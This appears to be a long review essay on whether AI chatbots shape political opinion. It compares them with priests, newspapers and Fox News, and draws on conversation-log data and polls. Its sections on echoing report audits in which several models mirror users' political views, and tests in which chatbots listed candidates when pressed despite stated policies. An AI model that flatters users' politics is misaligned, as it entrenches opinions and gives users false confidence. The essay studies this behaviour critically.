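Most of the political messages in the 4.3 million conversations that Zu analysed asked for practical help. A natural inference is that chatbots do not lead political opinion. Someone appealing against a benefit decision, for example, already knows what they want and uses the chatbot to help them get it. If most political use is like this, the chatbot resembles a clerk or an interpreter more than the neighbour whose view of the election people seek out. Zu does not draw this conclusion, however. Zu was asking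 whether chatbots are a new public square, coded only what users wrote, and did not measure whether replies changed anyone's mind.

Practical help can still frame a subject. Asking for an explanation is a practical request, but explaining a complicated subject is one of the things that made Stehr and colleagues' television presenters opinion leaders. It also matters little that the user starts the conversation and chooses the subject, because whoever answers still chooses what to say about it. The women of Decatur also counted as leaders when other people came to them for advice.

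*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways an answer can favour a side. It can treat one position as the only defensible one, use loaded contrasts or hedge one side more than the other, leave out one side's facts, or make moral judgments that go beyond the evidence. A summary of a housing bill could hedge unevenly or omit a fact without offering any opinion, and a user who asked for it because they had not read the bill may struggle to notice. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on chatbot interfaces, argues that small nudges of this kind can add up to significant influence. This is plausible, but the review does not measure the total.

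How much a chatbot can frame an issue depends on the task. It has very little room to do so when translating a tax form. It has more when drafting a letter to the council against a cycle lane, because it picks the reasons and the user then signs the letter. It has the most when someone asks what a new law does and why people object to it. The share of requests that ask a chatbot to explain something people disagree about is therefore a better indicator of its influence than the share of practical requests.

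### The chatbot as an echo

The echo argument starts from sycophancy, the flattering agreement that Rosen-Birch accused Burn-Murdoch of ignoring. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) uses a narrower term, "perspective sycophancy", for excessive mirroring of a user's viewpoint. Sycophancy comes at least partly from training, because developers train models to produce the kinds of answers people preferred in comparisons, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites earlier findings that this training can make sycophancy worse, and that larger models showed more of it on subjective questions, including political ones where the user had stated a side.

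The most detailed recent test is *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda 2026), which used 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In the abortion conversations, most of the scripted users first revealed a view, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, over several turns of small talk. The users then asked whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Answers that set out both sides without endorsing a position were counted as giving no view.

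| System | Answers giving no view | Average score when it gave one, from lowest to highest user group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | moderate throughout |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | none |

All five systems that ever gave a view moved toward the user's side. But only GPT-5.5 gave one in most of its answers, and the wide range for DeepSeek is based on about a quarter of its answers. Claude gave a view in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of those to everyone else.

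How much the chatbots agreed with users depended heavily on the topic. All six systems agreed with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, while five of them kept the same position with every user on climate change and Nazism. Timoneda takes this to mean that chatbots show restraint on politics because of policy, not because they are unable to echo users. A company can decide how much its chatbot echoes users on each topic.

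Survey questions produce larger shifts, perhaps because a list of options leaves a model less room to decline. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 questions on which American partisans differ. When the asker was unidentified, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the question began "As a conservative Republican", the figure fell to between 14% and 43%. When the asker was introduced as a progressive Democrat, it rose only to between 85% and 93%. Asked which answer an unidentified asker wanted, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. Part of a model's apparent political lean may therefore be an adjustment to the views it attributes to the asker.

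A chatbot can adjust its answers to a user's politics even when the user states no opinion. Fu and colleagues tested 13 models with a stated opinion, with a label describing the user's political type, and with both. Some models responded more to the opinion and others to the label. Giving both usually shifted a model's answers by less than the sum of the separate effects.

These tests show how models respond when they have information about the user's politics. In ordinary use they often have less, and the Princeton test of ChatGPT's memory found only small shifts on average. The intermediary argument also weakens the echo argument. If most people ask for practical help and never state a position, as Zu found, the chatbot has little to echo unless it can infer their politics from something else.

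Where a chatbot does echo its users' opinions, it is likely to entrench those opinions rather than lead them. An opinion leader draws followers toward a position it already holds, whereas an echoing chatbot takes its position from the user. Suppose a tenant who supports a rent cap and a landlord who opposes it both ask about the policy, and the chatbot agrees with each. Neither has moved toward the other, or toward any view the chatbot or its developer held beforehand. But each now has new reasons for their view and an apparently well-informed source on their side. If they forget that the chatbot agreed because of what they had told it, and take its agreement as independent confirmation, they will become surer than the evidence warrants and harder to persuade later.

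Experiments support the rise in confidence, though they involved personal disputes rather than politics. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 804 people considered quarrels in which most outside judges thought the person in their position was wrong. Those who read a flattering AI response rated themselves as more in the right than those who read one that agreed with the judges. The same happened when participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds.

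The obvious objection is that chatbots still influence voters when they echo their views. A voter who was wavering may stay put, and one who was already sure may become more willing to argue or turn out. Human opinion leaders also reinforce existing views, as Bennett and Manheim expected. Whether the echo counts as leadership therefore depends on whether the term covers reinforcing views or only changing them.

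A better reply is that chatbots don't echo both sides equally. GPT-5.5 told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strongly conservative users a compromise. If both groups believed these answers, the liberals would stay where they were and the conservatives would move toward the middle. Grok 4.3 did roughly the reverse, agreeing with conservatives and giving liberals centrist answers. In Timoneda's comparison, an earlier release, Grok 3, had accommodated liberals on abortion as well. A chatbot that agrees with only one side pulls the other toward that side, and the developer can change which side that is with a new release.

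### Where the two sides part

The disagreement is over five points, some more important than others. If few people see a chatbot's political answers, or if ordinary answers change nobody's mind, chatbots do not lead opinion, whatever their political lean. But they could still lead the people who ask them questions, even if those people never repeat what they read.

| Point in dispute | What would favour the view that chatbots lead | What would favour the view that they do not |
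|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Many people read chatbots' answers on public questions, including people without settled views | Such questions are rare and come mostly from people who have made up their minds |
| Lean | Answers favour the same side whoever asks | Answers follow each user's side, or take none |
| Effect without steering | Ordinary answers change opinions with no instruction to persuade | Opinions change only when a chatbot openly argues a case |
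| Trust in the source | Users think the chatbot is knowledgeable and has no stake in the issue | Users discount answers they dislike or suspect the company behind them |
| Onward spread | Users pass the chatbot's interpretation on to other people | The interpretation stops with the person who asked |

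## How far clergy, journalists and party leaders move opinion

The influence of preachers and newspapers is hard to measure because people choose which ones to follow. In a 2003 American survey, 33% of Fox News viewers wrongly believed that the United States had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, compared with 22% of the whole sample. DellaVigna and Kaplan point out in *The Fox News Effect* that the channel may have misled its viewers, or people who already believed this may have preferred the channel. The more convincing studies use cases where exposure to a message depended on something other than taste, such as a cable company's contract or hills that block a broadcast signal, or they assign people at random.

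### Catholic priests and the Nazi vote

After the German elections of September 1930, the Catholic bishops forbade believers to join or vote for the Nazi Party. The Church threatened those who disobeyed with excommunication, often shamed them in public, and urged Catholics to support its old ally, the Zentrum (Centre Party). The Protestant Church stayed neutral. Spenkuch and Tillmann (2014) estimate in *Elite Influence?* that Catholics were about 28 percentage points less likely than Protestants to vote Nazi in November 1932, when the party won 33.1% of the vote.

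Catholics and Protestants might have voted differently for other reasons, such as how they earned a living. Spenkuch and Tillmann therefore used the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, which let each German ruler choose his subjects' religion. The religious map of 1932 still followed those choices, which were made centuries before the Depression and so could not have been a response to it. The rulers' choices might have affected later voting in some way unrelated to religion, but that effect would have to exceed 12.5 points for the result to disappear.

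This shows that being Catholic mattered, but not necessarily that priests did. Better evidence comes from 138 Catholic clergy who had joined the Nazis or openly supported them, whose names Spenkuch and Tillmann took from earlier research. In villages within ten kilometres of one of these men, the gap between Catholics and Protestants in Nazi support in the 1933 election was at least 10 points smaller than elsewhere. Such priests could have settled in places that already favoured the Nazis, but in 1924 the gap was the same in both groups of villages. That check is fairly weak, since the Nazis had few votes anywhere in 1924.

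The bishops reversed their position in March 1933. Spenkuch and Tillmann's (2017) later summary of the research, *Who voted (and didn't) for Hitler, and why?*, reports that ordinary Catholics' relative resistance then crumbled as well. The evidence is only suggestive, because it relies on indirect signs of Nazi sympathy, but it implies that the Church's influence lasted about as long as its instructions.

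The Church also warned constantly against communism, with no visible result, since Catholics were as likely as Protestants to vote Communist. Spenkuch and Tillmann explain this with a model in which voters prefer parties close to their own views, and Catholics pay a penalty for abandoning the Zentrum:

value of a party = −(party's position − voter's position)² − penalty, if the party is not the Zentrum

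Suppose the scale runs from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right, with the Communists at 0.05, the Zentrum at 0.60 and the Nazis at 0.95. These positions are invented and leave out the other parties, but the penalty of 0.09 comes from the paper's own illustration. A Catholic at 0.85 values the Nazis at −0.10 and the Zentrum at −0.06, so votes Zentrum. A Protestant with the same views faces no penalty, values the Nazis at −0.01 and votes for them. A Catholic at 0.10 values the Communists at −0.09 and the Zentrum at −0.25, so votes Communist despite the penalty. The Church could hold voters who were already fairly close to its party, which stood somewhat to the right of centre.

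In this model the Church changes votes without changing anyone's views. A village priest could also see who had disobeyed the Church. Consistent with this, the gap between Catholics and Protestants was 10 to 14 points smaller in cities than in the countryside. Much of the largest effect in this literature may therefore come from social pressure, which a chatbot cannot apply.

Becker and Voth (2023) argue instead, in *From the Death of God to the Rise of Hitler*, that the Nazis did better where Christianity had shallow roots because the party offered a substitute religion with its own rituals and promises of redemption. Spenkuch and Tillmann had tested a related idea and found that the gap in Nazi support between Catholics and Protestants was no smaller where Catholics were less observant. Both explanations could be partly right, but shallow faith does not explain why the nearest priest's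 politics made a difference.

### A priest on the radio

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in the United States, had about 30 million weekly radio listeners in the 1930s and used his programme to attack Franklin Roosevelt. Terrain gave some places a better signal than others. In *Media, pulpit, and populist persuasion*, Wang used these differences to estimate the effect of the broadcasts, and found that exposure lowered Roosevelt's share of the vote in 1936. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang estimated the loss at about two percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure across places. The effect persisted after Coughlin left the air.

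Wang's two-point figure, though far smaller than 28, isn't directly comparable because it averages over everyone in a place, including people who never tuned in, and compares more exposure with less. Coughlin also had no way of knowing how a listener voted. He is a better precedent for a chatbot than the German bishops are, since he reached strangers at home and had to rely on what he said and how much they trusted him. But his listeners heard his position, his arguments and his personality week after week, and the voting figures can't separate the effects of these.

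### Latter-day Saints and ballot measures

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whose members are often called Mormons, seldom takes a public position on legislation, which makes it useful for studying what happens when it does. The political scientists David Campbell and Quin Monson argued in 2003 that its cues work only when the top leaders are unanimous and the church issues an official statement. According to Adkins (2018), members have generally followed such statements on ballot measures about alcohol and gambling. Welch, in *How Latter-day Saint Leaders Have Portrayed Immigration Over Time*, notes some exceptions but reads the research as showing that members follow their leaders even when this "runs counter to their ideological inclinations". That would be stronger evidence of influence than agreement among members who already shared their leaders' view.

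In 2018 the church opposed Proposition 2, a Utah measure to legalise medical marijuana. It issued two statements in April and May and sent a mass email to members. Adkins reports three polls of the most active members, who attend regularly and pay tithes:

| 2018 poll | Active members in favour | Active members against |
|---|---|---|
| February | 66% | 30% |
| May | 59% | 38% |
| August | 45% | 52% |

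Support among somewhat active members stayed about the same, so the drop probably didn't come from something that affected all Utahns equally. But active members could have heard other arguments against the measure, including the Utah Medical Association's. The polls don't show how much of the 21-point fall came from the church's authority and how much from its reasons.

Adkins's experiment comes closer to separating them. Students at several American universities read one of two real church statements about marijuana, or neither, and then said whether they favoured legalising it. One statement urged members to oppose recreational marijuana. The other took no explicit position but described drug abuse as an epidemic and warned of risks to young people's brains. Among Latter-day Saints, the explicit request lowered support for recreational use only slightly, and the difference was not statistically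 significant. Students of other faiths became more likely to support legalisation after reading either statement, as did students with no religion after reading the one about health risks.

The null result for members is weak evidence that the church no longer influences their opinions. Few of the Latter-day Saint students supported recreational marijuana, which left little room for a cue to lower that support, and many probably knew their church's view before the experiment began. The backlash among the other students is more interesting, and Adkins sees a parallel in Utah, where Catholic support for Proposition 2 rose by more than 10 points during the campaign. However, no group of students read the health warning without the church's name on it, so the backlash may have been a reaction to the church or to the warning.

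### Newspapers that changed sides

*The Sun*, then Britain's biggest-selling daily, had strongly supported the Conservatives for years. On the second day of the 1997 election campaign, it endorsed Labour's Tony Blair. Its owner, Rupert Murdoch, had reportedly ordered the switch, to the discomfort of the paper's political editor. Three smaller papers, the *Daily Star*, the *Independent* and the *Financial Times*, also endorsed Labour, which they had not done in 1992.

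Ladd and Lenz (2009), in *Exploiting a Rare Communication Shift to Document the Persuasive Power*, used a survey that interviewed the same voters four times before the newspapers switched to Labour and once after the election. They compared 211 readers of the four newspapers with 1,382 other voters. They grouped people by what they read before the switch, so nobody could have been counted as a reader because they picked a newspaper for its new support of Labour.

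| Voters | Voted Labour in 1992 | Voted Labour in 1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of the four papers | 38.9% | 58.3% | +19.4 points |
| Everyone else | 32.2% | 43.0% | +10.8 points |

Labour gained among both readers and non-readers, but its gain was 8.6 points larger among readers. That difference is the simplest estimate of the papers' effect. When Ladd and Lenz matched readers with very similar non-readers or adjusted for party, class, age and other differences, their estimates ranged from 9.6 to 14.0 points.

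When the survey asked in 1996 how people would vote, the papers' readers had not yet begun to move toward Labour any faster than others, which suggests that the papers were not following their readers. Ladd and Lenz also looked at 120 people who had stopped reading one of the four papers before the switch, and found them slightly less likely than others to move to Labour. An earlier study by Pippa Norris and colleagues found no effect from the *Sun*'s endorsement, but its first interviews took place after the papers had declared.

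Ladd and Lenz could not separate the effect of an endorsement from the effect of coverage, because British papers print their endorsements on the front page and slant their news to match. Their survey ended with the election, so they also couldn't tell whether the effect lasted. They found some signs that working-class readers and those struggling with mortgages were more influenced. Political knowledge made no detectable difference, although it is central to the receive-accept model.

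The estimates are also much larger than those of earlier studies of newspaper endorsements, which usually found effects of 1 to 5 points, possibly because those endorsements were mostly predictable. When a paper that had always supported the Conservatives comes out for Labour, a reader has some reason to think the case for Labour is strong. By Lupia and McCubbins's theory, readers who knew that Murdoch wanted favours from Blair should have discounted the endorsement, but presumably few of them did.

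### Fox News, town by town

Murdoch launched the Fox News Channel in October 1996. By November 2000, cable companies carried it in about 20% of American towns, and which towns got it depended largely on when their cable company had signed a contract. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared voting in 9,256 towns with and without the channel. Its arrival raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. The two groups of towns had shown no such difference in elections before the channel launched.

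This is an intent-to-treat effect, meaning the average effect of having the channel available, whether or not anyone watched it. To estimate the effect on viewers, DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated a persuasion rate, the share of people who encountered a message and were not already on its side whom it won over. In its basic form:

persuasion rate = change in vote share ÷ (share of people exposed × share not already on that side)

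In one version of their estimate, the channel added 0.42 points to the Republican vote share, and its availability added 12.7 points to the share of residents who recalled watching it in the past week. Dividing the first number by the second, with a small correction for turnout, gives a persuasion rate of 3.4%. Counting only the much smaller group who recorded at least half an hour of viewing in a diary raises the rate to 11.6%. Across all versions, the rate runs from 3% to 8% for the broad audience and from 11% to 28% for the narrow one. A persuasion rate for chatbots will likewise depend on who counts as a user.

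DellaVigna and Kaplan would expect the effect to fade if viewers gradually learned to allow for Fox News's bias, but it had not faded by 2004. Republicans also gained about 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which Fox News hardly covered, so the channel seems to have changed how people saw the parties in general. Part of the gain came from turnout, because conservatives in Democratic districts became more likely to vote.

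An earlier draft of the same paper had found no effect. But Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) later confirmed the approximate size of the 2000 result with a new dataset, and found that the effect had grown by 2008.

### Experiments with newspapers

*Does The Media Matter?*, by Bergan, Gerber and Karlan, describes an experiment in which randomly chosen people received a free subscription to the *Washington Post* or the more conservative *Washington Times* before Virginia's 2005 election for governor. Neither newspaper affected political knowledge, stated opinions or turnout, but the *Post* did affect reported votes. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated from the survey data that 36.3% of those who received the *Post* said they had voted for the Democrat, compared with 29.1% of those who received nothing, a persuasion rate of about 11%.

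The slant of the *Post* may not be the cause, because the *Times* also raised the Democratic vote, though not by a statistically significant amount, when its slant should have lowered it. Perhaps the news that autumn favoured the Democrat, whichever paper reported it. Votes in Virginia seem to have changed without a change in opinions, which is the reverse of Gabriel Lenz's finding that voters adopt their party's positions without voting on them.

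King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, got closer to isolating the effect of a journalist's choice of subject. They persuaded American news outlets to publish articles on chosen policy areas at times the researchers picked at random, then counted Twitter posts about each area. The articles led to 13,166 extra posts over the week, equal to about 62.7% of a normal day's volume, or roughly 9% of an ordinary week's. Different groups of the population responded similarly.

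The extra posts show what people discussed, which is only part of what they thought. An outlet can get people to discuss immigration without changing whether they want more or less of it. But choosing the subject is part of framing, and King and colleagues measurably changed what people discussed through ordinary journalism, without asking anyone to argue for a side.

### Candidates, a church and a thirty-second advertisement

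The effects of party leaders are difficult to isolate because a party's supporters already share many of its views. In 2004, voters in Utah considered an amendment defining marriage in the state constitution. The two candidates for governor publicly took opposite sides, and the Latter-day Saint church made a statement. *Cuegiving and Voter Behavior on Ballot Propositions* uses an exit poll to compare voters who knew of each position with voters who did not. Each candidate's position influenced only members of that candidate's party, while the church's position influenced voters across the political spectrum.

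The paper explains the difference with a model in which voters are unsure how far a measure would change the law. A voter who hears a cue moves part of the way toward what the source says, as in Burn-Murdoch's formula. The size of that move, or weight, is the source's credibility to the voter instead of a fixed 20%, and it falls as the voter's politics get further from the source's. For a group of voters, the average weight is the chance that they hear the cue multiplied by the source's credibility to them, much as in Zaller's model. A candidate's weight falls steeply among the other party's voters. The church's weight stayed high because it was well known and credible to most voters in Utah.

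In this model, the source tells voters what a measure does, and they decide whether they like it. If a credible source describes the marriage amendment as strongly conservative, conservatives support it more and liberals oppose it more. This may be why the amendment passed with only 66% of the vote in very conservative Utah, the tenth-highest share among the thirteen states that voted on the issue that year. Mississippi passed its version with 86%. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that everyone trusted to describe a bill accurately could leave its users further apart on whether to pass it, rather than bringing their opinions together as some expect.

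The exit poll is weaker evidence than the newspaper and Fox News studies, because nobody assigned voters to hear about the candidates' positions. Loyal party members may have been more likely to notice and remember what their candidate said. The pattern does fit Lenz's evidence on party leaders. It also suggests that voters mostly ignored the opposing candidate, whereas the students in Adkins's experiment moved away from the position of a church that was not theirs.

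Political advertisements provide a benchmark for persuasion by people whom the audience has no reason to trust. In laboratory experiments before three Californian elections in the early 1990s, Stephen Ansolabehere and Shanto Iyengar showed people a thirty-second advertisement for a candidate. According to DellaVigna and Kaplan's reanalysis of results from 1,716 people, one advertisement raised the share who intended to vote for its sponsor from 53.0% to 56.8%. The persuasion rate is about 8%, as high as the upper estimate for Fox News's broad audience.

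An advertisement in a real campaign would probably have less effect. Everyone in the laboratory watched it, no rival advertisement followed, and the researchers asked about voting at the end of the session, before the effect could fade. Most chatbot experiments resemble this one more than they resemble four years of Fox News, so the advertisement is the better first comparison for a chatbot that persuades people in a single conversation.

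### Comparing the effects

| Study | Source of influence | Effect | When measured | What people were exposed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spenkuch and Tillmann | German Catholic clergy | Nazi vote 28 points lower among Catholics than Protestants; gap at least 10 points smaller near a pro-Nazi priest | Elections of 1932 and 1933 | Instructions, penalties and parish life |
| Wang | Father Coughlin | Roosevelt's vote about 2 points lower per standard deviation of exposure | 1936 and later | Stance, arguments and weekly repetition |
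| Adkins | Church statements on marijuana | No significant change among members; backlash among others | Immediately | A bare request, or reasons with the church's name attached |
| Ladd and Lenz | British newspapers | 8.6 to 14.0 points toward Labour | After the election | Endorsement and slanted coverage |
| DellaVigna and Kaplan | Fox News | 0.4 to 0.7 points in a town; 3% to 28% of viewers not already Republican | 2000, with no decline by 2004 | Years of slanted coverage |
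| King and colleagues | News outlets' choice of subject | About 9% more discussion | Over one week | Articles on a chosen subject |
| *Cuegiving and Voter Behavior on Ballot Propositions* | Candidates for governor | Influence on their own party's voters only | Election day | A known position, with whatever else voters had heard |

The table reports effects on different scales. For Fox News, a half-point shift across a town and an 11% persuasion rate among committed viewers can describe the same votes. A rough calculation converts the British result to a persuasion rate. If readers of the four papers had moved toward Labour only as much as everyone else did, 49.7% of them would have voted Labour. The papers won over another 8.6% of their readers, or about 17% of the remaining 50.3%. That is twice the rate for the laboratory advertisement, although the newspapers had weeks to influence their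 readers.

The studies that found the largest effects are the least useful for isolating the effect of cues, because the German clergy and the British papers combined their stance with argument, repetition and, in the clergy's case, punishment. The one experiment that gave people only a religious authority's position found almost no effect among that authority's followers, most of whom already agreed with the position.

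### When people follow

Ladd and Lenz's highest estimates, from 12.7 to 25.7 points, were for habitual readers, who had named one of the four papers in every interview before the switch. These readers probably trusted their paper more than occasional readers did, but they also saw more of its coverage. The survey does not show whether trust or repetition explains the higher estimates. The group had only 102 people, so the top of the range is very uncertain.

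Television offers somewhat clearer evidence that repetition matters. Martin and Yurukoglu attribute the growth of the Fox News effect after 2000 partly to more viewing and partly to a more conservative slant. The chatbot equivalent would be a user who often asks about politics and gets the same lean each time. Someone who asks once before an election is more like a person who watched one advertisement.

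A leader's cue has less effect when someone contradicts it, especially someone on the same side. The pro-Nazi priests are the clearest case, because Catholics whose local priest contradicted the bishops could choose which to obey. Campbell and Monson's first condition, that church leaders must be unanimous, rests on the same idea. Competition from outsiders also seems to matter, since Fox News had a smaller effect in towns where cable carried more channels.

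In almost every study that could test for it, leaders had more influence on people who shared their religion or party. Coughlin moved Catholics more than other listeners, the Utah candidates moved their own parties, and the drop in support for medical marijuana was concentrated among the most active Latter-day Saints. The main exception is the church's wide influence on the marriage amendment, and even there some voters who heard its cue moved the other way. A chatbot can't draw on this loyalty, but it may provoke less backlash than a church or candidate does outside its own group, unless users come to see the chatbot or its maker as being on the other side.

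## How often people bring political questions to chatbots

A chatbot can influence someone's politics only if politics comes up in conversation. In Zaller's receive-accept model, the chance that it does is the chance of receiving a message. In records of real conversations, politics makes up a few percent of chatbot use, and elections well under 1% until shortly before a vote. Yet in one survey, two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. Much of the gap arises because surveys count people rather than conversations.

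### Politics in 4.3 million conversations

The conversations that Zu analysed come from three public archives, which collected them in different ways.

| Archive | How conversations entered it | Period | Conversations | Share with any politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | People used public ChatGPT services after agreeing to the release of their chats | April 2023 to July 2025 | 3,176,122 | 3.3% |
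| LMSYS-Chat | Visitors tried out models on a free comparison site and accepted its terms | April to August 2023 | 991,075 | 3.9% |
| ShareChat | Users of five chatbots published a conversation through a share link | April 2023 to October 2025 | 129,337 | 18.7% |

Across all three archives, the political share is 3.9%, but none of them is a random sample of chatbot users. ShareChat's share is probably so high because people publish conversations they think others will want to read. WildChat may be closer to ordinary use, although people who know strangers could read their chats might avoid asking some political questions.

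Zu defined politics broadly, counting a conversation as political if at least one of the user's messages concerned public power or governing. This included elections and wars, but also complaints to an agency and questions about how a benefit works. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini labelled the messages, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled them again as a check. On a test set of 3,000 messages, GPT-4.1-mini's labels matched those of human coders 85% of the time. It identified 92% of the messages that the coders considered political, but 23% of the messages it labelled political were not political according to the coders. The 3.9% figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

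Users sought information or explanation in 64.7% of the political messages. They asked for help with writing in 13.0%, asked the chatbot to summarise, translate or otherwise process a document in 11.8%, and expressed opinions or argued in 9.4%. These figures are approximate, since the model's labels for a message's purpose matched the human coders' labels only 64% of the time.

Zu counts all explanation as practical help, so the 64.7% includes both requests to explain a disputed law and questions about a filing deadline, which leave a chatbot far less room for framing.

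Elections and voting made up only 4.8% of political conversations in WildChat, or about 0.16% of all conversations. Policy and legislation accounted for 18.7% of the political conversations, and government services for about the same share. Looking only at election questions would miss most of the conversations in which a chatbot describes a public issue.

### After the 2024 result

The Associated Press called the American presidential election for Donald Trump on 6 November 2024. Zu compared WildChat conversations from shortly before and after the call by fitting a trend line to each period and measuring the jump between the lines. The share of conversations about politics rose by 3.9 percentage points among American users and by 1.0 point among users elsewhere.

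The tone of Americans' political conversations with the chatbot also changed. The share in which they took a position rose by 8.5 percentage points, and the share with emotionally charged language rose by 6.4 points. Neither share changed detectably outside the United States. Americans took positions more often even in political conversations that were not about the election. Zu is more confident about this change in tone than about the size of the increase in political talk, which depends on what counts as political. Most of the change in tone still appears when Zu moves the cutoff six hours earlier, so it probably began as the results came in overnight.

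Voting had ended by then, so a chatbot could still have affected how these users understood the result, but not how they had voted. Across the whole WildChat archive, users took a position in only 8.2% of political conversations, so chatbots rarely had a user's opinion to repeat.

### Claude and the midterms

Newer figures cover Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from a single week. The company published another analysis, *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), a month after the vote. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* uses data that Anthropic released for April and May 2026.

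| Period in 2026 | What counts | Share of American Claude conversations |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Politics or public record is the main subject | About 0.5% |
| One week before mid-October | Touches on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| The same week | Concerns elections or voting | 0.51% |
| The same week | Asks whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Election Day | Touches on politics | About 10% |
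| Election Day | Concerns elections or voting | More than 5% |

The spring and October figures for politics differ more than tenfold, seemingly mostly because they define politics differently. But the share of election questions did rise about tenfold between the October sample and Election Day. A yearly average would hide that people ask most when they are about to vote.

Free Systems found a smaller rise before the primaries. It compared eight states that voted in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the political share of conversations by about 20%. Eight states is a small sample, but related subjects such as geopolitics and personal finance showed no similar rise.

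Users asked whom or what to vote for in only one conversation in 10,000, or about 2% of conversations about elections. In the spring data, 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. According to Anthropic, people were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures than on prominent contests.

All these figures describe one company's product, and its users are not typical. Only about 50 to 90 people in each wave of a representative survey by Epoch AI said they used Claude. The most common subjects in the spring data were business operations and homework. People who use a chatbot mainly for companionship might bring politics to it more or less often.

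### What people tell pollsters

Survey figures are much larger. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 21% of American adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterms. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a National Conference on Citizenship survey that asked about looking up election information, where the figure was two in five.

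Metaxa and Engler collect several other polls. In the week before the 2024 British election, 13% of eligible voters used chatbots for election information. In March 2026, 46% of Americans said they got news from AI at least occasionally, and 39% said they had used it to understand politics at least rarely. The 39% would include someone who had done this once in two years.

The highest figures are hard to reconcile with Pew's. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew figures cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Together, these figures imply that about 21% of adults use a chatbot to search for information of any kind. If 40% had looked up election information with AI, many of them must have used something other than a chatbot, such as the AI summaries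 above Google's search results, or misremembered. Use may also have grown between the surveys.

Surveys about news in general point to lower use. Zu cites a 2025 survey by Lipka and Eddy in which a small minority of Americans said they used chatbots for news or political information. Zu also cites cross-national surveys by Ross Arguedas (2026) that found such use uneven and largely practical. The AP-NORC figure seems the safest estimate for the midterms because it covers a specific task, but it includes people who only planned to do it.

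### From conversations to people

A small share of conversations can involve a large share of people because each person has many conversations. If a fraction p of all conversations concerns a subject, and each user has n conversations, then

share of users who raise it at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula assumes that every conversation is equally likely to turn to the subject, whoever is having it. Using Anthropic's October shares and three invented levels of use over an autumn gives these results:

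| Conversations per user | Any politics (5.75%) | Elections or voting (0.51%) | Whom or what to vote for (0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 69% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 80 | 99% | 34% | 0.8% |
| 200 | Nearly 100% | 64% | 2.0% |

If 0.5% of conversations are about an election and each user has 80 conversations, a third of users would raise an election at least once. If half of adults use chatbots, that is 17% of all adults, not far from the AP-NORC figure.

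The assumption is generous, because people interested in politics will ask repeatedly and others will never ask. If each user has 80 conversations and 0.51% of them are about elections, the average is about 0.4 election conversations per user. If everyone who asks about elections has four such conversations, only 10% of users ask, or 5% of adults. The surge just before the vote would raise both estimates. So the logs and the AP-NORC poll can both be roughly right, but the logs alone can't show how many people had the election conversations.

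Chatbot users are less likely to encounter any single issue than politics in general. When Velez and colleagues instructed a chatbot to work one economic policy into ordinary conversations, 40% of its users never encountered the subject in eight weeks. Someone who asks about an election may not ask about the tax or ballot measure that a company or campaign cares about.

### When people ask whom to vote for

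Before the 2024 election, OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, even when users explicitly asked. In the Princeton test of its memory, ChatGPT almost never endorsed a candidate outright. But in an NPR test, four of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when testers persisted, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

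A user can also get a recommendation by stating a goal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat named Taylor who asked Claude about the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Taylor wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt, and asked for progressive sources and strategic options. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. Taylor's values did not change, but Claude gave advice on a choice that was still open.

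How good such advice is depends partly on whether it matches the voter's own views. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested this with 6,022 people who had voted in the German election of 2025. Each had told a survey where they stood on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate policy, on scales from 1 to 11, and how important each issue was to them, from 1 to 5. The researchers gave these numbers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, without the voters' age, class or education, and asked which party each person should support. They then scored every party for every voter, using experts' estimates of the parties' positions:

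match = −(sum of importance × distance between voter and party on each issue)

A voter two points from a party on immigration loses 10 points if the issue is very important to them, and 2 points if it hardly matters. The best possible score is zero.

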